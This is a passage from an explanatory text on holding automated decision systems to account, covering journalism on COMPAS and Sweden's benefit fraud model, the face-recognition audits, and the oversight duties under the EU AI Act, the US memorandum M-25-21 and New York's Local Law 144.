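Before publishing, the journalist sends the office her findings and method and gives it time to reply. This is fair to the office and protects her, because its staff may spot a mistake. Finally, she publishes as much of the data as privacy allows, so others can repeat the calculation.

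### COMPAS

ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, did nearly all of this in its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, the reoffending score. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, based the scores on answers to 137 questions, which defendants gave or staff took from criminal records. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe revealed the basics of its formula shortly before publication but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

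The reporters therefore worked from outcomes. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County, Florida, because it used the scores to decide whom to release before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the scores of the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong.

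COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10. The reporters counted 5 and above as higher risk because Northpointe's guide said supervising agencies took more interest in medium and high scores. They counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

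| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Scored as higher risk, among those not rearrested (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Scored as low risk, among those rearrested (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those scored as higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not to have a higher-risk score, and white reoffenders were much more likely than black reoffenders to have a low one. The choice of cut-off doesn't explain the difference. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rate for black defendants rose to about three times the rate for white defendants.

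In July 2016 Northpointe researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan published a reply arguing that ProPublica had failed to allow for the groups' different base rates, and that the scores were equally predictive for both races. The bottom row of the table shows that defendants with a higher-risk score had roughly the same chance of rearrest whether they were Black or white.

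Both sides had described the same scores correctly, and Chouldechova's equation showed how that was possible. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan independently proved a similar result in 2016. Chouldechova's equation also gives a rough estimate of how much the base rates mattered. If white defendants had been rearrested as often as Black defendants, while their scores kept the same PPV and miss rate, their false positive rate would have risen from 23 to 38 per cent, closing about two thirds of the gap with Black defendants.

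Mathematics alone can't determine which measure a court should care about. A judge needs the positive predictive value to interpret one score. A defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate, because she may wait in jail needlessly. ProPublica was right to report that this burden fell more heavily on Black defendants, but the disparity alone could not show that Northpointe's tool was a worse predictor for them.

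ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data, which the economist Matias Barenstein explained in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up unless they had already reoffended, which left too many reoffenders in the data. With the correct cut-off, the two-year reoffending rate falls from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. False positive and false negative rates hardly change, but the PPV, the share of higher-risk defendants who were rearrested, falls with the reoffending rate. If the error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the PPV falls from 61 to about 52 per cent, so the scores were less reliable than either side had claimed.

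Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data. Teachers still use the data, and *Predicting Crime*, an online programming lesson, has students load the file and recalculate the results. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the data to test whether COMPAS predicted well at all, a question the fairness dispute had pushed aside. They gave short descriptions of defendants to people recruited online, most of whom had no training in criminal justice. Groups of these people were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A simple formula that used only age and previous convictions did as well as the groups.

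The article changed research more than it changed the courts. Two months after it appeared, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that judges could consider COMPAS scores when sentencing, provided that they received written warnings. One warning had to mention studies that raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as higher risk, so the criticism did reach judges. Northpointe became part of Equivant in 2017 and kept selling the tool. Corrections departments in Wisconsin and New York were still using it in the 2020s. No official count of its users exists, so it is hard to say how many dropped it because of ProPublica's article.

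### Sweden's parental benefit model

In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of Försäkringskassan, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. The agency pays parents who take time off work to look after a sick child. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, the agency had used machine learning since 2013 to score applicants for the risk of fraud or error, and a high enough score triggered an investigation.

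Lighthouse Reports (2024) sent its first request in October 2021, and the agency rejected it immediately. Over the next three years the reporters sent dozens more and went to court twice. The agency wouldn't say how many people its models had flagged, arguing that the answer would help fraudsters. As a test, the reporters asked for figures the agency had already printed in its annual reports, and it refused to release those too, calling them confidential. An official accidentally copied one of the reporters into an email that read "let's hope we are done with him!"

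The reporters got around the agency's refusals through a 2018 report by ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency. ISF had concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally, which the agency disputed. When the reporters asked ISF for the data behind the report, it gave them the dataset the agency had withheld.

The dataset covered 6,129 people whose applications the agency had investigated in 2017, and recorded whether investigators found a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases made the analysis possible because they showed how often each group made mistakes, regardless of whom the model suspected. Lighthouse combined the two samples to estimate rates for all of that year's roughly 977,730 applicants.

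| Comparison | How much likelier the model was to select them | How much likelier it was to flag them if they had made no mistake | How much likelier a flag was to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with men | 1.5 times | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background with Swedish background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| No degree with a degree | 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
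| Below-median income with above-median | 3.0 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

These ratios compare small numbers, because the model selected only about one applicant in 200. But an investigation could delay the money for those it selected, and Lighthouse describes parents who couldn't pay for essentials while they waited.

The result for women is the most damaging. With COMPAS, different base rates accounted for most of the gap in false positives. In the Swedish random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so base rates can't explain the gap there. Flags on women were also no more reliable than flags on men. The model flagged women more often and missed more of the men who had made mistakes.

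The agency has a better defence for the other groups. The model's flags were more likely to be right for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish background, which an official who cares mainly about finding mistakes could call a success. But people with a foreign background still made up a larger share of the model's selections than of the mistakes in the random sample.

Lighthouse also ran the data through a fairness test that the agency had designed after ISF's criticism. A group failed the first step only if its share among the people selected was at least double or at most half its share in the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. Lighthouse calculated that the model could have selected nearly four times as many women as men and still passed. Only the comparison by education failed and therefore needed the second step, which it passed,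 so under its own rules the agency could have used the model unchanged.

The reporters also questioned the agency's estimates of fraud. Caseworkers had found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2 per cent of a random sample of applications. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, although nobody had checked whether the parents had meant to cheat. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications met that threshold. With a threshold of four days, just over 6 per cent would have. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two.

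Eight academics advised on the analysis. Amnesty International (2024) also reviewed it, but called for the agency to stop using such systems on the day of publication, so its support was not an independent check. The data was seven years old, and the reporters received a separate version for each characteristic, so they couldn't examine combinations such as foreign-born women. Without access to the model, they couldn't find out why it favoured some groups over others.

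The agency didn't dispute the calculations. Anders Viseth, the official in charge of its fraud algorithm, argued that being investigated was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always made the final decision. When the reporters asked why, in that case, the agency had a procedure for equal treatment, it said it had considered one "appropriate".

### A case closed without a ruling

The government took no action against the model. In February 2025 an opposition member of parliament asked whether the minister for social insurance, Anna Tenje, would act on the reported faults. In her written reply (Socialdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2024/25:728 av Isabell Mixter (V) Försäkringskassans användning av AI*), Tenje defended the checks, pointed out that staff reviewed every flagged case, and assumed that the agency was applying the law correctly.

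On 19 June 2025 the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection of the agency. Its letter announcing the inspection, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the Lighthouse article as one of the reasons. IMY asked how the selection worked, whose data the agency used, and whether the agency had assessed the risks to privacy. It reminded the agency that it had to answer, and that IMY could issue a reprimand, order changes or impose a fine.

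The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November without deciding whether the model had been lawful. IMY explained in one paragraph that it had no reason to investigate further because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped and the agency had no current plans to resume it.

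The article clearly led to the inspection. The timing suggests that the inspection led to the withdrawal, but this is less certain. The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so that it could check compliance with the EU's AI Act. It also said that employers now send it data on absences, which should make checks fairly accurate without the model. If so, the agency had less need for the model at a time when it was also becoming harder to defend.

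IMY's choice is understandable, because regulators have limited staff and the parents applying that autumn no longer faced the risk. But the decision didn't help parents whom the model had flagged over the previous 12 years. Any of them who wants compensation would have to prove the case alone, and most don't know that a model selected them. The agency's own data protection officer had questioned the system's legality in 2020, and that question is still unresolved. A ruling might have favoured the agency, since Tenje had pointed to a law that expressly allows it to use personal data in its checks. Even a ruling in the agency's favour would have clarified the law for other authorities. Instead, they can learn from this case that an agency may end an inspection by withdrawing the system.

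The lack of a ruling mattered almost at once. A government inquiry had proposed that the agency should be able to do more data analysis to select cases for checks, and that its methods, models and risk factors should stay secret where disclosure could defeat their purpose. Sweden's human rights institute, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter, opposed the plan in *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro* (2026). The institute found it remarkable that the inquiry hadn't discussed earlier experience with AI in social insurance, including the withdrawn model. The inquiry could hardly have ignored a formal finding that the agency had broken the law. The agency has not given up the technology. In a job advertisement from March 2026, *Analytiker/Data Scientist inom bidragsbrott i Stockholm* (2026), Försäkringskassan boasts of how far it has come in using AI against benefit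 crime.

### Evidence that publicity changes conduct

A single case can't show how often exposure works, because the owner might have changed course anyway. The nearest thing to a test of exposure in AI began with an academic audit. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men, but wrong about as many as a third of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies, and the press covered the findings widely.

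In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the companies' updated programs. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
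| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had named cut their error rates by 18 to 30 percentage points, while Amazon and Kairos, which they hadn't named, did about as badly as the others had before the audit. This looks very much like an effect of publicity, but it isn't proof, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the first time, and they may have improved too. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, so they could have improved on those more than on others. Amazon could presumably have read about the audit, yet its program still had the problem, so the fear of being named next evidently doesn't always lead a company to fix its system.

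Better-controlled evidence comes from fields outside AI. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines passed a set amount, usually $40,000 or $45,000. An employer fined slightly more than that is much like one fined slightly less, except for the publicity. The economist Matthew Johnson used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to isolate the effect of a press release on other workplaces. In later inspections, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the publicised employer had 73 per cent fewer violations. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

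In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter followed the local facilities of American listed companies before and after a newspaper closed and publicity became less likely. Violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15 per cent, which suggests that the violations became more serious. The data covers only violations that the authorities discovered, so the true increase could be larger if closures also mean fewer tips to inspectors.

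These two studies make it plausible that organisations running automated systems behave better when they expect someone to write about them, but we can't assume the effects would be as large for AI. OSHA issues a press release after an inspection and a fine, so a factory manager who reads it knows which rule the neighbouring factory broke and that an inspector could visit his own. Someone running a welfare model who reads about the Swedish one learns that reporters disliked the result, but not what error rate would have been acceptable or whether anyone would punish a bad one. Local papers also cover factories that people can see and smell, while benefits claimants may not know that the office uses a program at all. The deterrent effect is therefore probably weaker for AI, except where a regulator has already said what counts as a violation.

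### Where investigations fall short

A system may be shut down before journalists get the records they requested about it. NBC New York asked the city for the contracts behind the MyCity chatbot more than two years before March 2026, according to Hoodline's *Mamdani’s Open-Gov Talk Hits a Wall as City Sits on AI Secrets* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the broadcaster's report. Mayor Adams's administration kept extending its deadline until he left office. The technology office sent a 697-page general agreement for Microsoft services instead of the chatbot contracts and closed the request, then reopened its search after the reporters objected. By then Mayor Mamdani had taken the bot down, so the public had not seen the contracts when it debated whether to keep the bot.

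Private suppliers add to the secrecy. Amnesty International investigated Denmark's welfare algorithms from May 2022 to April 2024, according to its account on the website of GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. NNIT, a company that had a contract with the Danish authorities, cited confidentiality and declined to discuss the contract's terms. In Sweden, access could get worse. Since December 2025, a law has let public authorities share more personal data with one another, and the inquiry's proposals would let the agency disclose less about what it does with such data.

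Few newsrooms have the money for three years of requests, or someone who can work with the results. The Markup, which exposed the errors in New York's chatbot, became part of the Californian newsroom CalMatters in 2024. Northwestern University's 2025 survey of American local news counted 136 newspaper closures in a year and 213 counties without any local news source. In July 2025 Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasters such as Michigan Public, which had reported on Tessa. The corporation that distributed the money voted to dissolve in January 2026. Much of the remaining specialist work depends on grants, and a grant usually pays for one investigation, not for someone to check the same agency every year.

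News stories also need people whom readers can picture. ProPublica opened *Machine Bias* with Brisha Borden, a Black teenager who had taken a child's bicycle, and Vernon Prater, a white man with a record of armed robbery. COMPAS rated her high risk and him low risk, and only he reoffended. The pair made the finding easy to grasp, but the reporters could also have found two defendants with the opposite pattern, and only the error rates show which pattern is more common. A reporter who starts from complaints will also tend to miss false negatives, as the benefits office would, because these can include people who should have received help but don't know that a system overlooked them.

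Reporters make analytical mistakes too, even in the most prominent part of a story. Lighthouse's summary of the Swedish investigation describes all of the roughly 6,000 people in the dataset as flagged by the algorithm, but its methodology shows that the agency picked more than 1,000 of them at random. This error is harmless because the methodology is public and the calculations use the right numbers. The extra reoffenders in ProPublica's data mattered more, and Barenstein published his correction only about three years later. An agency that disputes an investigation can easily say that the reporters got the statistics wrong, and readers can't judge who is right unless both sides publish their data.

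Reporters' hardest limit to get around is that they can't make anybody answer. ProPublica never got COMPAS's full formula, and when the Swedish reporters asked Viseth whether his agency should be more open, he told them "I don't think we need to be." IMY, which can require answers, got its reply in 11 weeks, two weeks past the deadline. Reporters can, however, prompt a body with that power to use it. In late 2026 IMY opened another inspection, of a tool that Sweden's employment service uses to decide who may join a job-matching programme. Omni's *Arbetsförmedlingens AI-system ska granskas* notes that the newspaper Aftonbladet had earlier reported descriptions of the tool as a black box. IMY went further than it had with the Social Insurance Agency, where it began with a letter. According to Dagens PS's *Kritiserade AI-algoritmen granskas*, it scheduled a visit for late November at which officials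 would have to demonstrate the live system, and planned to interview caseworkers who use the tool in the weeks after the visit.

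## Rules that apply before and during use

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency had been scoring parents for about 12 years when IMY opened its inspection, and the agency withdrew the model before IMY could rule on it. Legislators have tried to make such checks happen earlier by setting rules that an organisation must meet before it switches a system on and while the system is running.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both public and private bodies. In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave federal agencies a year to meet minimum standards or stop using their riskiest AI. This memorandum, usually called M-25-21, came from Russell Vought, who runs the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote.

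### From a ban to a duty to stop

A ban can rule out a purpose before the benefits office buys anything, as the AI Act does with some kinds of social scoring. If the purpose is lawful, registration puts the program on a public list, where a reporter or a claimant can find it. The vendor or the office tests the program to measure its errors before it affects real payments. In an impact assessment, the office writes down who could be harmed and what it would do about the harm. The cleaner receives a notice that a program scored her claim.

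Once the program is running, a named person oversees it. Logs record its inputs and outputs so that an investigator can reconstruct the cleaner's score a few months later. Monitoring can find errors that testing missed, and an incident report brings serious ones to an authority's attention. If the office can't meet the conditions, it has to stop using the program.

| Tool | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | M-25-21 (high-impact systems) | Local Law 144 (hiring tools) |
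|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Some uses | None | None |
| Public register | Vendors and public deployers register | Agencies publish a yearly inventory | None, but employers post audit results |
| Testing before use | The vendor | The agency | An independent auditor, within the past year |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies and some private ones | Yes, with a reviewer inside the agency | None |
| Notice to people affected | Yes | None | Ten business days before use |
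| Human oversight | Yes | Yes | None |
| Logging | Automatic, kept for at least six months | No fixed duty | None |
| Monitoring | Vendor and deployer | The agency | A new audit every year |
| Incident reports | To a national authority | None to an outside body | None |
| Duty to stop | The deployer suspends use, or an authority orders action | If a minimum practice is missing | If there is no current audit |

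### A welfare program under the AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The benefits office's program would fall under Annex III if it learned its scores from data. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so the text below describes what the office and its vendor will have to do then.

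The vendor does most of the work before the sale. It must identify and reduce the risks, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give the office instructions that state how accurate the program is. It must also test the program against metrics and thresholds it has chosen in advance. It then declares that the program conforms to the Act, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. Vendors based outside the EU have the same duties, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

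For most uses in Annex III, no outsider has to approve the vendor's declaration. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes clear that only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need an outside assessor among these uses.

The office has to assess the program's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers how the office will use the program, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The office sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI systems and puts a summary in the EU database. While using the program, the office must follow the vendor's instructions, check that the data it enters is relevant and representative, keep the logs, and watch for problems.

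Under these rules, the letter the cleaner received would no longer be enough. The office must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to help decide her claim. If the decision seriously affects her, she can also ask for an explanation of the program's part in it.

### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override the output, and stop the system (summarised in Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). The vendor must design the system so that they can do this. Under Article 26, the office must assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority to carry it out.

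This is a stricter standard than a promise that a member of staff makes the final decision. The Australian delegate's role would not meet it, because the delegate could not override the result. The European Commission took the same view of classification in draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until June 2026. According to Bauer, under the draft, adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn its output in practice.

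A caseworker can have every power in Article 14 and still approve nearly everything, as many reviewers do in experiments. Regulators usually check only whether the office appointed and trained somebody, which reveals little about whether that person could catch an error. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that they can't check more than this. But an authority could have the office slip 50 files with known errors into the ordinary queue and count how many the caseworkers catch. The Act doesn't require such a test.

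### Reporting an incident and ordering a recall

Suppose an analyst at the office reviews a year of the program's flags and finds that it wrongly flags mothers far more often than fathers. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful sex discrimination would be such a breach. A single wrongly stopped payment probably wouldn't count unless it led to more serious harm.

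1. The office tells the vendor immediately, then the national authority. If it has reason to think that normal use of the program endangers people's rights, it must also suspend use.
2. The vendor reports to the authority as soon as it establishes that the program caused the incident, or probably did. It has at most 15 days from learning of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for some very widespread breaches and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
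3. The vendor investigates and corrects the fault. It may not alter the program in a way that could hide the cause before it has told the authority.
4. The authority can evaluate the program. If the program breaks the rules, the authority can order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most.
5. If the vendor doesn't act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the program itself.

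The Act defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to "prevent an AI system in the supply chain being made available on the market". A recall aims at "the return to the provider or taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. If the authority ordered only a withdrawal, the vendor could no longer sell the program to other towns, but the cleaner's own office could keep running it. She would need a recall, which for software usually means that the vendor or the office disables it.

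An authority can also demand action against a program that meets every requirement but still endangers people's rights. But the procedure depends on somebody noticing the pattern. If nobody at the office had compared the flags, there would have been nothing to report and the 15 days would never have started.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, delayed them by 16 months. It also gave makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, another year.

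| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the most harmful practices, and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including welfare, hiring and credit |
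| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the transparency duties were not postponed with the rest, though companies whose systems already generated text or images before August got four more months to mark that content as artificial. Incident reporting was not formally postponed either. But the duty applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are postponed, so it probably has little effect before December 2027.

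Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) dates the new bans to 2 December. The bans show how hard it is to word a limit. They cover systems designed to make the banned material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. But for adults, the ban applies only to realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. An edited photograph that puts a stranger in revealing clothes can fall outside it, and Grok's limit on nudity had much the same gap.

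The European Union said it delayed the rules because the technical standards defining compliance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule. It argued that starting on time would have raised costs without giving anyone a clear way to comply. This is a fair argument, since a vendor with no standard to follow will probably pay consultants for documents that may turn out to be the wrong ones.

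The delay leaves the people these systems score with less protection. Until December 2027 the Act doesn't oblige the benefits office to tell the cleaner about her score or to assess the program's effect on her rights. Data protection law, which IMY used in Sweden, still protects her. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of the standards, but the final text sets fixed dates. These are easier to plan for, but the standards may not be ready by then either.

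The delay also lets more systems in under the old rules. A vendor that lawfully supplies one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep supplying that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design, at which point all the duties apply at once. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and then avoid a major redesign, even if they find a serious fault. For systems intended for public authorities, the Act as passed in 2024 required compliance by August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

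Some of the other amendments weakened duties. For example, organisations originally had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they have to take measures to support that knowledge. Others could help. For example, deployers may now process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The European Union gives risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example of where such bias can arise. A benefits office could use such data to check for disparities it otherwise couldn't measure, but the Omnibus states that this permission creates no duty to look for bias.

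### The American deadline

M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI is high-impact in 15 categories of use, including detecting fraud in government benefits. For each high-impact use, an agency must meet seven minimum practices, and it does not have to wait for technical standards before applying them.

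1. Test the AI before deployment. An agency that can't see the vendor's code can send the system queries and study the answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't work on the system must review and the official who accepts the risk must sign.
3. Monitor the AI for harmful effects.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
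6. Give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all of this. If a use didn't comply, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

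The Biden administration had already issued a similar memorandum in March 2024. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the two. The 2024 version also required agencies to notify people in plain language, let them opt out of some uses, and look for discrimination in advance. The 2025 version relies more on appeals afterwards, which help only people who know that AI affected their case.

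There were signs before the deadline that some agencies were behind. Agencies were supposed to publish compliance plans by the end of September 2025, but FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found only about 20. It found neither a plan nor the AI strategy that was also due for nine of the roughly two dozen largest agencies.

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some uses stopped. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and either retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department's inventory listed one high-impact use as retired, but a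 spokesperson said the department hadn't decommissioned any.

Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, including a records management system at the Environmental Protection Agency and two of Microsoft's Copilot tools at a Department of Energy national laboratory. The change freed the Copilot tools from the minimum practices. These decisions may well have been correct, because an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But the inventories give no reasons, so readers can't tell whether an agency was correcting a mistake or choosing a convenient label.

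FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the Department of Energy didn't class the tool as high-impact. Officials evidently had easier ways to avoid the requirements than writing a justification and sending it to OMB.

The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories or responded to FedScoop. Homeland Security's failure to do either matters most, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by biometric matching. The department had been partly shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said everyone knew the deadline was coming.

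The rule led some agencies to stop some uses, which many AI policies have not done. It worked on agencies that were willing to report. For the others, OMB would have had to find the non-compliant uses and insist that they stop, and FedScoop doesn't report that it did. People affected by these uses can't easily step in either, because Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public.

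### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the percentage of the group that the tool selects, divided by the highest percentage for any group. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under ordinary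 discrimination law. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who do the job well.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because the duty covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer that gives the score no more weight than other factors can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to disclose that conclusion. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or has no duty to publish.

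In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department, which had received two complaints about hiring tools in two years. When the Comptroller's auditors called the city's 311 line with test complaints, three quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

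Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people are poor evidence that employers were complying. The department was relying on complaints, but rejected candidates rarely know that software ranked them, so hardly anyone was able to complain. The department broadly accepted the Comptroller's recommendations, which included looking for violations more actively.

### Who decides whether a rule applies

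In all three cases, the organisation that would have the duty makes the first decision about whether it applies. Local Law 144 is the loosest, because an employer can decide in private. Under M-25-21, an official who thinks a use isn't high-impact, despite being in a category presumed to be, must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons.

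The AI Act lets a provider treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its assessment and register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration, but the EU's data protection authorities objected that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption too freely. The final text keeps registration but requires less information. The exemption doesn't cover any system that profiles people, so it wouldn't cover the benefits office's program.

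Self-classification is hard to avoid, because no authority could examine every piece of software before anyone used it. But regulators then concentrate on systems whose owners have admitted that the rules apply. They can miss wrongly exempted systems, just as the benefits office's program missed some overpayments, and the same remedy would help. An authority could draw a random sample of exempted systems each year, read the owners' reasons, and check whether staff use the output as the owners claim. It could do this with the EU database or the American inventories, but not in New York, where nobody has a list of the employers that decided they were exempt.

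A definition can also exclude a harmful system. M-25-21 doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote, and the AI Act's definition of AI leaves out much of the same software. Australia's aged care algorithm is rules-based, so it would probably have fallen outside both.

### Documents, staff and missing tests

An organisation can complete all the paperwork for a system that works badly. The Veterans Affairs inventory has nine completed fields for each of 90 systems, but no error rates for the systems. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed the monitoring plan as unfinished and the independent review as not done. The inventory was useful here because it contradicted the spokesperson, though it would have been more useful if it had included an error rate.

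Checking performance takes expertise. The New York department found one problem where the Comptroller's auditors found 17, so a better-equipped team could have found at least some of the violations it missed. Langevin expects a similar gap between federal agencies. Homeland Security has established review bodies, whereas the small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still working out its procedures, even though risk scores are especially contentious in criminal justice. She also cites research from 2023 in which fewer than 40 per cent of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies could be verified, so the problem predates this memorandum.

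More staff wouldn't settle what counts as good enough. The AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, M-25-21 requires "suitable" oversight, and Local Law 144 requires a number but attaches no consequence to it. To make fairness easier to check, Teodorescu and colleagues propose a public dashboard where vendors would report several fairness metrics from yearly self-assessments, with a flag showing whether an outsider had audited them. Vendors could overstate their own results, but published figures are easier to challenge than a statement that the vendor considered bias.

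A law could specify what an organisation must publish instead of setting a single limit on one error rate. Such a limit would be a mistake, because groups with different base rates can't have equal results on every measure. The benefits office might have to publish, for each group, both error rates and the share of flags that are correct, along with the limits it set before it saw the results. The office would still choose its own priorities, but it couldn't quietly change them after a bad test.

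### What strict rules cost

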